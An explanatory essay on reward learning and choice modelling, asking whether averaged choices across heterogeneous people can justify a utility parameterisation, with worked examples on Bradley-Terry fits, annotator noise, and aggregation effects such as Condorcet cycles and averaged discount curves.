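# Can group-level choice patterns validate a utility parameterisation when individual preferences differ widely?

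## Reward learning and the choice of a parameterisation

Reward learning means inferring what people value from their choices. It produces a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a reward function, and economists call it a utility function. Developers use reward learning when they want a system to pursue something that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as a well-executed backflip or a helpful answer.

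Researchers cannot infer a reward function from choices alone. They also need a formula that connects values to choices, and they often set some of the numbers in it before looking at any data. The formula and those preset numbers together are the parameterisation. Researchers need to justify it, and a common justification is that average choices across many participants change as the parameterisation predicts, even though the participants differ widely.

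### From comparisons to utilities

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. One neural network learned a reward function from the answers while another learned to act to earn that reward, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers of language models call the same idea reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers then train the model with a reward function fitted to those answers.

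The step from answers to numbers needs a choice model, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

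Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow utilities. If u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, a chooser with β = 1 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A steadier chooser with β = 3 picks A about 95% of the time, and a more erratic one with β = 0.2 picks it about 55% of the time, although all three have the same utilities.

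Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer utility differences from choices. Suppose someone compares A and B a hundred times and picks A 73 times. Maximum likelihood selects the utility difference that makes those choices most probable, which is log(73/27), or about 0.99, when β is 1. The model can reproduce any frequency for a single pair of options, so fitting one pair doesn't test it. A third option makes the model testable. If the same person also picks B over C 73% of the time, the utility differences add up and the model predicts that they will pick A over C about 88% of the time. A frequency of 60% in a large sample would be evidence against the model.

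The zero point and scale of the utilities are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would not single out one value for either. Adding a constant to every utility leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. So does doubling every utility while halving β, because, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) explains, the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the utility difference. Researchers usually fix the zero point and scale by convention, setting one utility to zero and β to 1.

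Within those conventions, the method is well supported. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. That condition matters a great deal because it covers everything the researcher decided before fitting.

### What the researcher fixes beforehand

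The choice rule is one such decision. Ten options make 45 pairs, so there are 45 choice probabilities that could in principle vary freely, but the Bradley–Terry model derives them all from nine utility differences. It therefore rules out cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues list this among its main limitations. The logistic curve is optional too, since the older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution instead. Christiano and colleagues altered the rule by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people keep making slips even when one clip is far better. They also gave early and late moments in a clip equal weight, and noted that discounting would also have been reasonable.

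When outcomes are uncertain, the researcher must also specify how people treat risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B. Both think they have about a 50% chance of a table at A and are certain of one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. Since their utilities and beliefs match, Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute the different choices to different attitudes to risk. They acknowledge that Kate might instead value reliability, which would make her utilities different from Nate's, but they prefer to treat risk separately. Either approach can describe the two diners, and choosing between them is part of choosing a parameterisation.

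Choosing the wrong parameterisation can distort the reward that the data were supposed to determine. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and created artificial users whose true rewards they knew. Some users weighted each outcome by its probability, as expected utility theory prescribes. Others overweighted rare events and losses, as described by prospect theory, a descriptive account of risky choice. A learner that assumed expected utility did best when the users followed it. When they did not, the learner kept choosing actions that were noticeably worse by the users' own values, even as the training set grew. Tung and colleagues suggest that the learner distorted the reward to fit the users' risk attitudes. The study had no human participants, so it shows that this error is possible but not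 how common it is.

### Isoelastic utility and one gamble

Much of the argument over fixed risk parameters concerns a single family of curves. Isoelastic utility gives a wealth of x the value

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η), with u(x) = log x at η = 1.

The parameter η sets the degree of risk aversion. At η = 0 the utility curve is a straight line and a person cares only about average wealth. Positive values bend the curve so that each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the one before, and negative values describe someone who seeks risk. This family includes the attitude to risk in the utility function, which Clatterbuck and colleagues chose not to do.

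A person with 1,000 points can keep them or toss a fair coin that brings their wealth to 1,500 on heads and 600 on tails. With η = 0, they compare 1,000 with the average outcome, 1,050, and take the gamble. With η = 1, they average the logarithms of the two outcomes, which gives the logarithm of about 949. This is less than 1,000, so they decline, and if the gamble were compulsory they would pay up to about 51 points to avoid it.

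The choice switches from accepting to declining at an η of about 0.49. Ignoring noise, one acceptance therefore shows only that η is below 0.49, and narrowing the range takes many gambles with different switching points. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, used such bounds as a second way to estimate η, alongside a logistic choice rule with its own β.

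The effect of a given β depends on η. At η = 0, accepting the gamble is worth 50 units of utility more than declining, and β = 0.02 gives a 73% chance of accepting. At η = 1, accepting is worth only 0.053 units less than declining, and the same β makes the two choices almost equally likely. A 73% chance of declining would require a β of about 19. An estimate of β is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding η, and an analyst who fixes a single β in advance may be restricting η unintentionally.

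The reason for singling out 0 and 1 comes from ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which people try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over time. Suppose the coin toss repeats and always adds 500 points or subtracts 400. Accepting gains 50 points a round on average, and η = 0 gives the growth-maximising policy, which is to accept. Now suppose the toss always multiplies wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. One win and one loss turn 1,000 points into 900, so a person who keeps accepting will almost surely see their wealth dwindle in the long run. Here η = 1 gives the growth-maximising policy, which is to decline. The theory thus supplies a parameter mapping, a rule that assigns every person η = 0 in additive situations and η = 1 in multiplicative ones.

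### One utility for everyone, or one each

It is also necessary to ask whose utilities the numbers represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that all annotators share one preference mechanism in the standard RLHF model. The result is a pooled fit, which estimates one set of parameters from everybody's choices as if one person had made them all. An individual fit estimates the parameters separately for each person.

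Suppose Ann picks A over B in 95 of 100 comparisons and Ben does so in 51 of 100. With β set to 1, their individual fits give utility differences of 2.94 and 0.04. Pooling their answers gives 146 choices of A out of 200, or 73%, and a utility difference of 0.99. This pooled estimate describes neither Ann nor Ben, and it is also well below the mean of their individual estimates, 1.49. The individual fits are ambiguous too. Ben may be nearly indifferent between A and B, or he may have a clear preference and answer carelessly. His hundred answers can't distinguish these explanations because they provide information only about the product of β and the utility difference.

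Researchers pool data across people for practical reasons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes learning a reward for every individual as impractical at scale with finite data. It also warns that a family of models that can fit each person may contain none that fits the population. Some studies give each annotator a personal β but use the same utilities for everyone. This allows for differences in how consistently people choose, but hardly for differences in what they want. Liu and colleagues see the central difficulty as deciding, before any fitting, whether the target is an average utility, a subgroup's, a personal one or some robust aggregate.

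With enough choices per person, researchers can directly compare ways of pooling data across people. Skjold and colleagues had up to 160 decisions from each participant in each of two sessions. They fitted the data with full pooling, which treats the group as a "single super-individual", with no pooling, and with partial pooling, in which each person has their own parameters but the group's distribution pulls the estimates towards one another. Partial pooling explained the choices far better than either of the other two methods.

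### The argument from group patterns

The experiment by Skjold and colleagues is a current example of this defence. Fifty-eight participants in Copenhagen learned how abstract images changed their wealth, by fixed amounts in an additive session and by fixed factors in a multiplicative one, and then chose between coin-toss gambles built from those images. Ergodicity economics predicts that everyone will have η = 0 in the additive session and η = 1 in the multiplicative one. The experiment compared this with a version of expected utility theory in which η differs from person to person but stays the same across sessions. The group estimates were 0.10 for the additive session and 1.06 for the multiplicative one. An earlier experiment by David Meder and colleagues, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found a similar shift in 18 people. Skjold and colleagues also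 report individual estimates, so their case does not depend on a group mean alone.

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) cites both experiments as evidence that the growth-based account predicts human behaviour better, and recommends the approach for machines too. Its main argument for the approach is that the theory does not depend on psychology, so the human data are only part of the support. A developer can also choose a utility function without using data on human risk-taking. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) applied the isoelastic formula to a language model's harmlessness scores and chose the logarithmic curve because it was part of the combination of settings that won most often in validation.

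Anyone who does want to get from averaged choices to a parameterisation fit for use needs four premises:

1. *Averaged choices really do follow the pattern the parameterisation predicts.* This is false if the averages, measured again in a fresh and adequate sample, move some other way or by a clearly different amount.
2. *What holds of the group holds of its members.* A group pattern produced by people most of whom do not show it themselves would refute this.
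3. *No rival parameterisation predicts the same pattern.* It takes only one rival, with different utilities or a different choice rule and the same predicted averages, to make this false.
4. *The parameterisation that describes choices is the one a system should optimise.* This fails if the choices contain mistakes, habits or responses to the experimental setting that people would not want a system to act on.

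Therefore the parameterisation is right.

The word "right" in that conclusion covers two claims, that the formula describes people and that a machine should maximise it. Skjold and colleagues argue for the descriptive claim, which needs only premises 1 to 3. A developer who relies on their data to build η = 1 into a system also needs premise 4.

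## How much people differ, and how much of it is noise

Premise 1 requires that choices averaged over the participants follow the pattern the parameterisation predicts. How firmly an experiment can establish this depends on how much the participants differ, which is hard to measure because answers would vary from person to person even if everyone had the same utilities.

### Where the spread comes from

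Suppose fifty people each see forty pairs of chatbot answers, one short and one long, and pick one answer from each pair. Some pick the long answer nearly every time and others rarely do. This may be because some want detail and others find it tiresome. They may also differ in how consistently they choose the answer they prefer (their inverse temperature). Some may have no settled preference about length and pick an answer only because the task requires one.

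Ratings add further spread because people use scales differently. A generous rater may give 80 out of 100 where a strict rater with the same opinion gives 60. Binary choices avoid this, since even someone who likes everything has to pick one of the two options.

Chance adds to these differences. A person with a fixed 60% probability of picking the long answer will pick it 24 times in 40 on average, but may well pick it 21 or 27 times. Heterogeneity means the real differences in taste and consistency that would remain if everyone answered an unlimited number of questions.

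A few dozen binary choices by one person can have several explanations. Someone who picks the long answer in 24 of the 40 pairs may, like Ben choosing between A and B, have a weak preference or a strong one expressed erratically. They may also prefer the long answer every time but attend to only one pair in five and guess at the rest. Or they may have firm preferences that depend on the question, such as wanting detail about their health and brevity about train times. They may even be guessing every time, since forty tosses of a fair coin give 24 or more heads about 13% of the time.

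*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) separates preference from consistency by assuming that all annotators share one reward function. Each annotator's consistency, which the model predicts from characteristics such as age, multiplies the reward differences. An inconsistent annotator then gives answers close to 50:50 on every pair, whereas a pair that splits even the consistent annotators must contain two responses of similar quality. The paper still has to fix part of the multiplier in advance, just as researchers usually fix β at 1. The separation depends heavily on the shared reward function, because if each annotator can have their own, preference and consistency again become hard to tell apart.

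### Subtracting chance

In the example, suppose the average share of long answers is 0.60 and the standard deviation of the fifty individual shares is 0.20. If everyone had the same 0.60 probability of picking the long answer, chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.60 × 0.40/40), or about 0.08. The observed spread is much wider, so these people do differ in how likely they are to pick the long answer.

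Independent sources of spread add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations. Let τ² be the variance of people's true probabilities. Someone with probability p contributes a chance variance of p(1 − p)/40, and the average of p(1 − p) across the group is 0.24 − τ². Therefore

0.20² = τ² + (0.24 − τ²)/40,

which gives τ² ≈ 0.035 and a true standard deviation of about 0.19. Chance accounts for only about an eighth of the observed variance.

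That result depends heavily on having forty choices per person. With four choices each, fifty identical people would produce a standard deviation of about 0.24, so an observed 0.20 would be no evidence of heterogeneity. The calculation also treats any influence that lasts the whole session as part of a person's preferences. Someone who is tired that afternoon counts as having different preferences, and only a session on another day could show whether the difference persists.

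The same differences make the average share less certain than it would be if people were alike. Fifty people making forty choices each produce 2,000 choices, but these are not independent. Once an analyst knows that someone picked the long answer in 35 of their first 39 pairs, the fortieth choice adds little information about the population. It is sounder to treat each person's share as one observation, which gives a standard error (the typical error from sampling) of 0.20/√50, or 0.028, about the same as 300 independent choices would give. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.54 to 0.66. Treating all 2,000 choices as independent would give a standard error of √(0.24/2000), or 0.011, and an interval of about 0.58 to 0.62.

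Asking the same people more questions barely helps. If these fifty people made eighty choices each, their answers would be about as informative as 320 independent choices, and even unlimited choices would only raise that to about 344. A hundred people making forty choices each would provide the equivalent of 600. In a regression, analysts can make the same correction with clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity among one person's answers. If all fifty people see the same forty pairs, the answers are also clustered by pair, and analysts must account for this if they want to generalise to other pairs.

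### Disagreement about chatbot answers

Feedback on language models has the same structure, with many judgements from each of a limited number of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a language model, then held about six conversations with models, some on any topic and others on their values or something controversial. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings of replies from 21 models, or about 46 ratings per person. Kirk and colleagues clustered their standard errors by person when they analysed which topics people raised.

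Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. Average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less on how important it is that a model reflects their values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and random ratings would have a standard deviation of about 29. Since each person answered the question only once, we can't tell from the spread in ratings alone whether opinion is divided or many people have no firm opinion.

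Kirk and colleagues found that people differed in which replies they liked even when their prompts were nearly identical, so differences in topic don't explain all the disagreement. One cluster of such prompts, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. In the sample matched to the US census, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four. Both results mix taste with noise, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders add noise within each person and make scores harder to compare between people.

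If the differences in PRISM are stable tastes, a model trained on one person's ratings should please that person more than a model trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by bringing back 530 of the participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred both the model tuned on their own ratings and the one tuned on pooled ratings to the other two, an untuned model and one given information about them in its prompt. Individual tuning had only a marginal advantage over pooled tuning. This may be because people have more in common than their PRISM ratings suggest, but the training data also contained only a few conversations per person, and tastes may have changed in two years. Pooled training can also pick up some personal differences, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions.

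Participants in PRISM mostly rated replies to their own prompts. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used a common pool of 1,761 prompts with responses, all related to gender. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on five-point scales, giving 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and in 85.3% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

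Noise alone could produce that figure, even though it suggests overwhelming disagreement. Three raters with identical opinions would fail to agree unanimously 84% of the time if each gave their shared rating half the time and otherwise missed it by one point, up or down with equal probability.

Noise is less likely to explain differences that follow the raters' backgrounds. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These groups may differ in their judgements or in how they use the scale. Background explains only part of the spread. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Among raters of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44. They also fitted a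 model with a separate baseline for each participant, but this baseline combines a person's opinions with their habits in using the scale. The study has no repeat ratings, so it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

Disagreement among experts can also reflect either noise or different standards. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. This rate could come from experts who have identical standards but each pick the better report 83% of the time, or from perfectly consistent experts with different standards.

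Forcing people to choose may also create disagreement, because someone who finds two answers acceptable may have little reason to pick the same one each time. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many of three responses to a prompt as they liked, with three people judging each prompt. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and on 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. They interpret this as evidence that several answers can be valid from different cultural perspectives. But accepting responses at random at the same 65% rate would produce such a majority on about 80% of prompts, so the overall acceptance rate is the more secure finding.

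### Answers without a settled preference

Everything so far assumes that people have preferences and express them with more or less noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is often unjustified in reward learning. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. They call an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude. Other answers express constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Some are measurement artefacts, which arise when someone misreads the task. The rest reflect genuine preferences, although these may not be fully formed.

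Reward learning already allows for inconsistent choices. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a model that treats choice as probabilistic will infer a weak preference for A, and developers can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object to doing the same when someone has no preference or when their answers depend on wording or on which option comes first. An annotator who always picks the left-hand answer would look indifferent if the order were random, although their behaviour is perfectly predictable.

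Some PRISM participants rated the same exchange more than once, and their scores sometimes varied widely. One person gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

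Their broader estimates of inconsistency are hard to interpret. In the main analysis, 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items from PRISM received scores at least 15 points apart, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs did. Even in the main analysis, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses. A rater who gives unequal scores to two different replies to one prompt may simply have liked one more.

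A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. On a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0, and the average across annotators moved from 79.6 to 64.7. Wording can therefore shift a group average as well as add noise to individual answers.

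Having people judge the same pairs again on another day would help separate these possibilities. In the example of short and long answers, suppose each person has their own probability of picking the long answer, which is the same for every pair. People would then repeat their own choice about 59% of the time, whereas two people would agree about 52% of the time. The difference, 0.07, is twice the variance of people's true probabilities, so it gives a second estimate of heterogeneity. If people instead had firm views that depended on the question, they would repeat nearly all their choices, and if they were guessing, they would repeat about half.

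The little repeat data available suggests that preferences are quite unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. When they had originally called a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance, compared with 34 of 46 in the other cases. Agreement between different people is often no lower. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites 63% for judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and 73–77% for text summaries, but warns that such figures are not directly comparable across studies. To estimate heterogeneity by comparing agreement within and between people, researchers need both measures from the same task.

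People can also disagree with one another even when each person's judgements are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet when annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Low agreement alone is therefore not evidence of carelessness, though these figures may not carry over to preferences because the annotators were judging similarity.

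Repeats can also mislead, because people may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are, or change their minds for good reasons. Repeats don't detect differences in interpretation either. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean supportive will both look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, and suggest other methods, such as interviews, for detecting these differences.

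### What a significant group trend establishes

In the example, the average share of 0.60 is 3.5 standard errors above one half, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This supports the claim that the average probability of picking the long answer is above one half in the population these fifty people represent. It doesn't show that most people in that population have the same preference to a similar degree. If people's true probabilities follow a bell curve, about three in ten pick the short answer more often than the long one.

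Experiments such as those on risk usually test whether choices change between conditions. Suppose a new instruction raises the average share from 0.60 to 0.66. If a different fifty people receive the instruction, with the same spread as before, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04 and the change could easily be chance. If the same fifty people take part in both conditions, their stable differences cancel out. The standard error would then be about 0.014 if everyone's probability rose by the same amount, which would put the change more than four standard errors from zero. The standard error would be larger if people responded differently to the instruction. An analysis that treated all 4,000 choices as independent would give a standard error of 0.015 in every case.

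Averaging over more people reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove errors that push in one direction. Guessing pulls every choice share towards one half. If ten of the fifty people guess on every pair, an overall average of 0.60 means the other forty average 0.625. Guessing can leave the direction of a trend unchanged but distort its size, which matters when a parameterisation predicts a specific amount of change. A change in wording between conditions could also create a trend, as the reactor requests show.

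Replication in new people is the most direct test of premise 1, and the amount of data it takes varies. In PRISM, rankings of language models based on 100 people varied considerably from one sample to the next. Results were far more stable in the data behind *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concern how people want advertisements placed in chatbot answers. Aggregate preferences from random halves of the data had a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. In research on risk, the experiment by Skjold and colleagues serves as a replication of the earlier one by Meder and colleagues.

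An average can be reliable even when people differ widely. With a thousand people making forty choices each, the average share in the example would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the standard deviation of people's true probabilities would still be 0.19.

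## When an average describes none of the people averaged

Premise 2 requires that what is true of the group is also true of its members, and even a simple average can fail this requirement. In 1906 visitors to a livestock show in the west of England guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton calculated that their average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's true weight. Individual guesses ranged from under 1,000 pounds to over 1,400. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) point out in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* that only one visitor guessed 1,197, so it would be odd to report that people judged the weight perfectly.

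Readers of research still take group results to describe individuals. McManus and colleagues showed 588 members of the public and 244 researchers the results of a psychology experiment, followed by a claim about how "people" had judged something. Most readers thought the claim was about most of the participants. Yet McManus and colleagues found published claims of this kind that described only a minority of participants, sometimes a tiny one.

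The mismatch is hardest to notice when different people see different conditions. McManus and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which some participants rated how large the number 9 is, others rated 221, and 9 got the higher average rating. People probably compared each number with others of similar length. Nobody believes that 9 is larger than 221, but researchers couldn't tell this from the data because no participant rated both. The risk experiment by Skjold and colleagues avoids this problem because the same people took part in both sessions.

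### Curves that change shape

Averaging can also produce a pattern with a different mathematical form from any individual's. Suppose two people each discount future money at a constant rate. Someone with discount rate r values one unit of money received after t years at e^(−rt) units today. The patient person's rate is 0.05 and the impatient person's is 0.5.

| Delay in years | Value to the patient person | Value to the impatient person | Average value | Constant rate that would give the average |
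|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.607 | 0.779 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.082 | 0.430 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.007 | 0.307 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.368 | less than 0.001 | 0.184 | 0.08 |

The group appears to discount at a declining rate, though neither person does. At long delays the impatient person contributes almost nothing to the average, so the group's discount rate approaches the patient person's.

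An analyst who treated the averaged curve as one person's would predict a pair of choices that neither person makes. On that curve, 120 points in a year are worth about 93 points today, so the analyst would predict taking 100 points now. If both payments are ten years further away, the 120 points are worth about 35 and the 100 points about 31, so the analyst would predict waiting. This reversal would suggest that people make plans they later abandon, but the patient person waits in both cases and the impatient person takes the earlier payment in both.

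The average curve for a whole population can exactly match a rival theory. Suppose each person discounts at a constant rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. The average value of a point after t years is then 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic formula, a standard alternative to constant-rate discounting.

Psychologists debated this problem in the 1950s when studying learning curves. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) traces the debate to Sidman, Hayes, Bakan and Estes, who examined which laws of individual learning still hold for averaged data and how to test those that don't. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) discusses a well-known case in which people learn through sudden insight. Suppose ten people each fail at a task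 until they see the trick and then always succeed. If a different person sees it on each of ten successive trials, the group's success rate climbs steadily from 10% to 100%. The averaged curve looks like gradual learning, even though every individual learned suddenly.

The same issue later arose over whether improvement with practice follows a power law, in which the relative rate of improvement falls over time, or an exponential law, in which it stays constant. Some researchers found exponential curves in individuals' data. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, suggest that both sides could be right, because averaging exponential curves tends to produce something close to a power curve. They cite simulations by R. B. Anderson in which averaging several other kinds of curve also produced power-like curves. A good power-law fit to group data is therefore weak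 evidence about how any individual learns.

### Majorities and combinations

Counting choices can create patterns as well. Ingham (2013) gives an example about a government at war, which can escalate, withdraw or carry on as before. With one person for each point of view, the rankings are:

- Escalate, withdraw, carry on.
- Withdraw, carry on, escalate.
- Carry on, escalate, withdraw.

Two of the three people prefer escalating to withdrawing, two prefer withdrawing to carrying on, and two prefer carrying on to escalating. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, a central example in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

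A psychologist who reports the more popular option in each pair is in effect taking a majority vote on each pair. Regenwetter and colleagues (2008) argue in *Behavioural social choice* that researchers who study individual choice need to watch for the paradoxes of voting, because they routinely aggregate data. In Ingham's example, someone who tested the pooled choices for cycles would conclude that people lack consistent preferences, even though each of the three people has them.

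The opposite error matters more for premise 2. Suppose half a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, while the other half has the reverse preferences. The group then splits 50:50 on every pair. The Bradley–Terry model fits these pooled choices perfectly by giving the three options equal utilities, but no utility function could represent any member's preferences.

Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, argue more generally that people who all obey one theory may collectively appear to obey a competing one, as in the discounting example, or a version of their own theory with quite different implications. They stress that replication, larger samples and better data don't help, because the distortion is present in the population itself. A study of a million people, half with a discount rate of 0.05 and half with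 0.5, would produce the same declining rate as the two people above, with a smaller margin of error. So the replications that support premise 1 are not evidence for premise 2.

Pooled choices can still rule out some claims about individuals, even when they can't establish the claim a researcher wants to make. A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences that make up a cycle. If everyone has such a ranking, the three majorities can't add up to more than 200%. In Ingham's example, they add up to exactly 200%. Three majorities of 80% would add up to 240%, so at least 40% of the people would need to have cyclic preferences, leaving aside slips and guesses.

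Theories that combine several effects face a further difficulty, because the people who show all the effects can't outnumber those who show the rarest one, and may be far fewer. In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang compare this to the Linda problem, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

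Their main example is the 1979 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory. For the Allais paradox, one of the effects in that paper, participants made two choices. In the first, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so expected utility theory allows people to prefer the 2,500 gamble both times or neither time. Based on these two percentages alone, the share of participants who broke this rule could be anywhere from 65%, if the minorities in the two choices were different people, to 99%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

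Regenwetter and colleagues calculated such bounds for twelve effects in the paper. One effect had an upper bound of 77%, so at most 77% of people could show all twelve. Possibly nobody does. Even if every effect were as common as the data allow, the percentages of people who don't show each effect would add up to 134%, which is enough for everyone to lack at least one. As a rough guide, about 24% of people would show all twelve if the effects were that common and statistically independent.

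These bounds don't estimate how many people fit the theory, and a theory with adjustable parameters needn't require everyone to show every effect. But at least one combination of effects seems to exist only in the aggregate. Researchers on consumer choice have tried to explain three effects with a single model. An option can lose support when a similar one appears (the similarity effect), gain support when a clearly inferior version of it appears (the attraction effect), or gain support by lying between two extremes (the compromise effect). Smith and Little cite work by Liew and colleagues in which these effects didn't occur together in any single person. A model built to produce all three at once would then describe the group but none of its members.

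### Biases that cancel out

The average may also be accurate when the individuals are not. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) examined this in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, using an unusually large amount of data per person. Eleven people watched a computer draw red and green rings from a virtual box and used a slider to report the probability that the next ring would be green. The mix of rings changed occasionally without warning. Each person saw 10,000 draws over ten sessions and earned money for accuracy.

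Earlier studies of such tasks had found that typical estimates were close to correct across the whole range of probabilities, and the median response in these data was too. To see whether this held for individuals, Khaw and colleagues compared each report R with the estimate B of an ideal observer who had seen the same draws and made the best possible use of them. They fitted the equation

log(R/(1 − R)) = a + w log(B/(1 − B)) + noise.

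A person with a = 0 and w = 1 is unbiased. Reports are too close to 50% when w is below 1 and too extreme when w is above 1. If a is positive, the person reports too high a chance of green throughout.

The individual values of w ranged from 0.41 to 1.82. Five people gave reports that were significantly too close to 50%, five gave reports that were significantly too extreme, and only one gave reports consistent with no bias. Setting aside a and the noise, when the ideal estimate was 90%, the person with the lowest w would have reported about 71% and the person with the highest about 98%. The mean value of w was 1.026, which corresponds to a report of just over 90%. A model with no distortion would therefore describe the average well, even though it would be a poor description of nearly everyone in the group.

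Chance can't explain differences this large, given so many draws per person. The differences were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between people's w in the first and second halves of the sessions. But not every bias cancelled out. Eight of the eleven people had a significantly positive a and only one had a significantly negative one, so the group slightly overestimated the chance of green.

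A pooled fit gave a different result from the mean of the individual fits to the same data, which came from the draws after which people moved the slider, about 9% of the total. Treating all these adjustments as one person's gives a w of 1.155, which suggests that the group exaggerates. One likely reason for the difference is that people with a high w tended to adjust the slider more often and so supplied more of the pooled data. The pooled fit also estimated more noise, 1.02 compared with an average of 0.83 in the individual fits, because it counted stable differences between people as random error.

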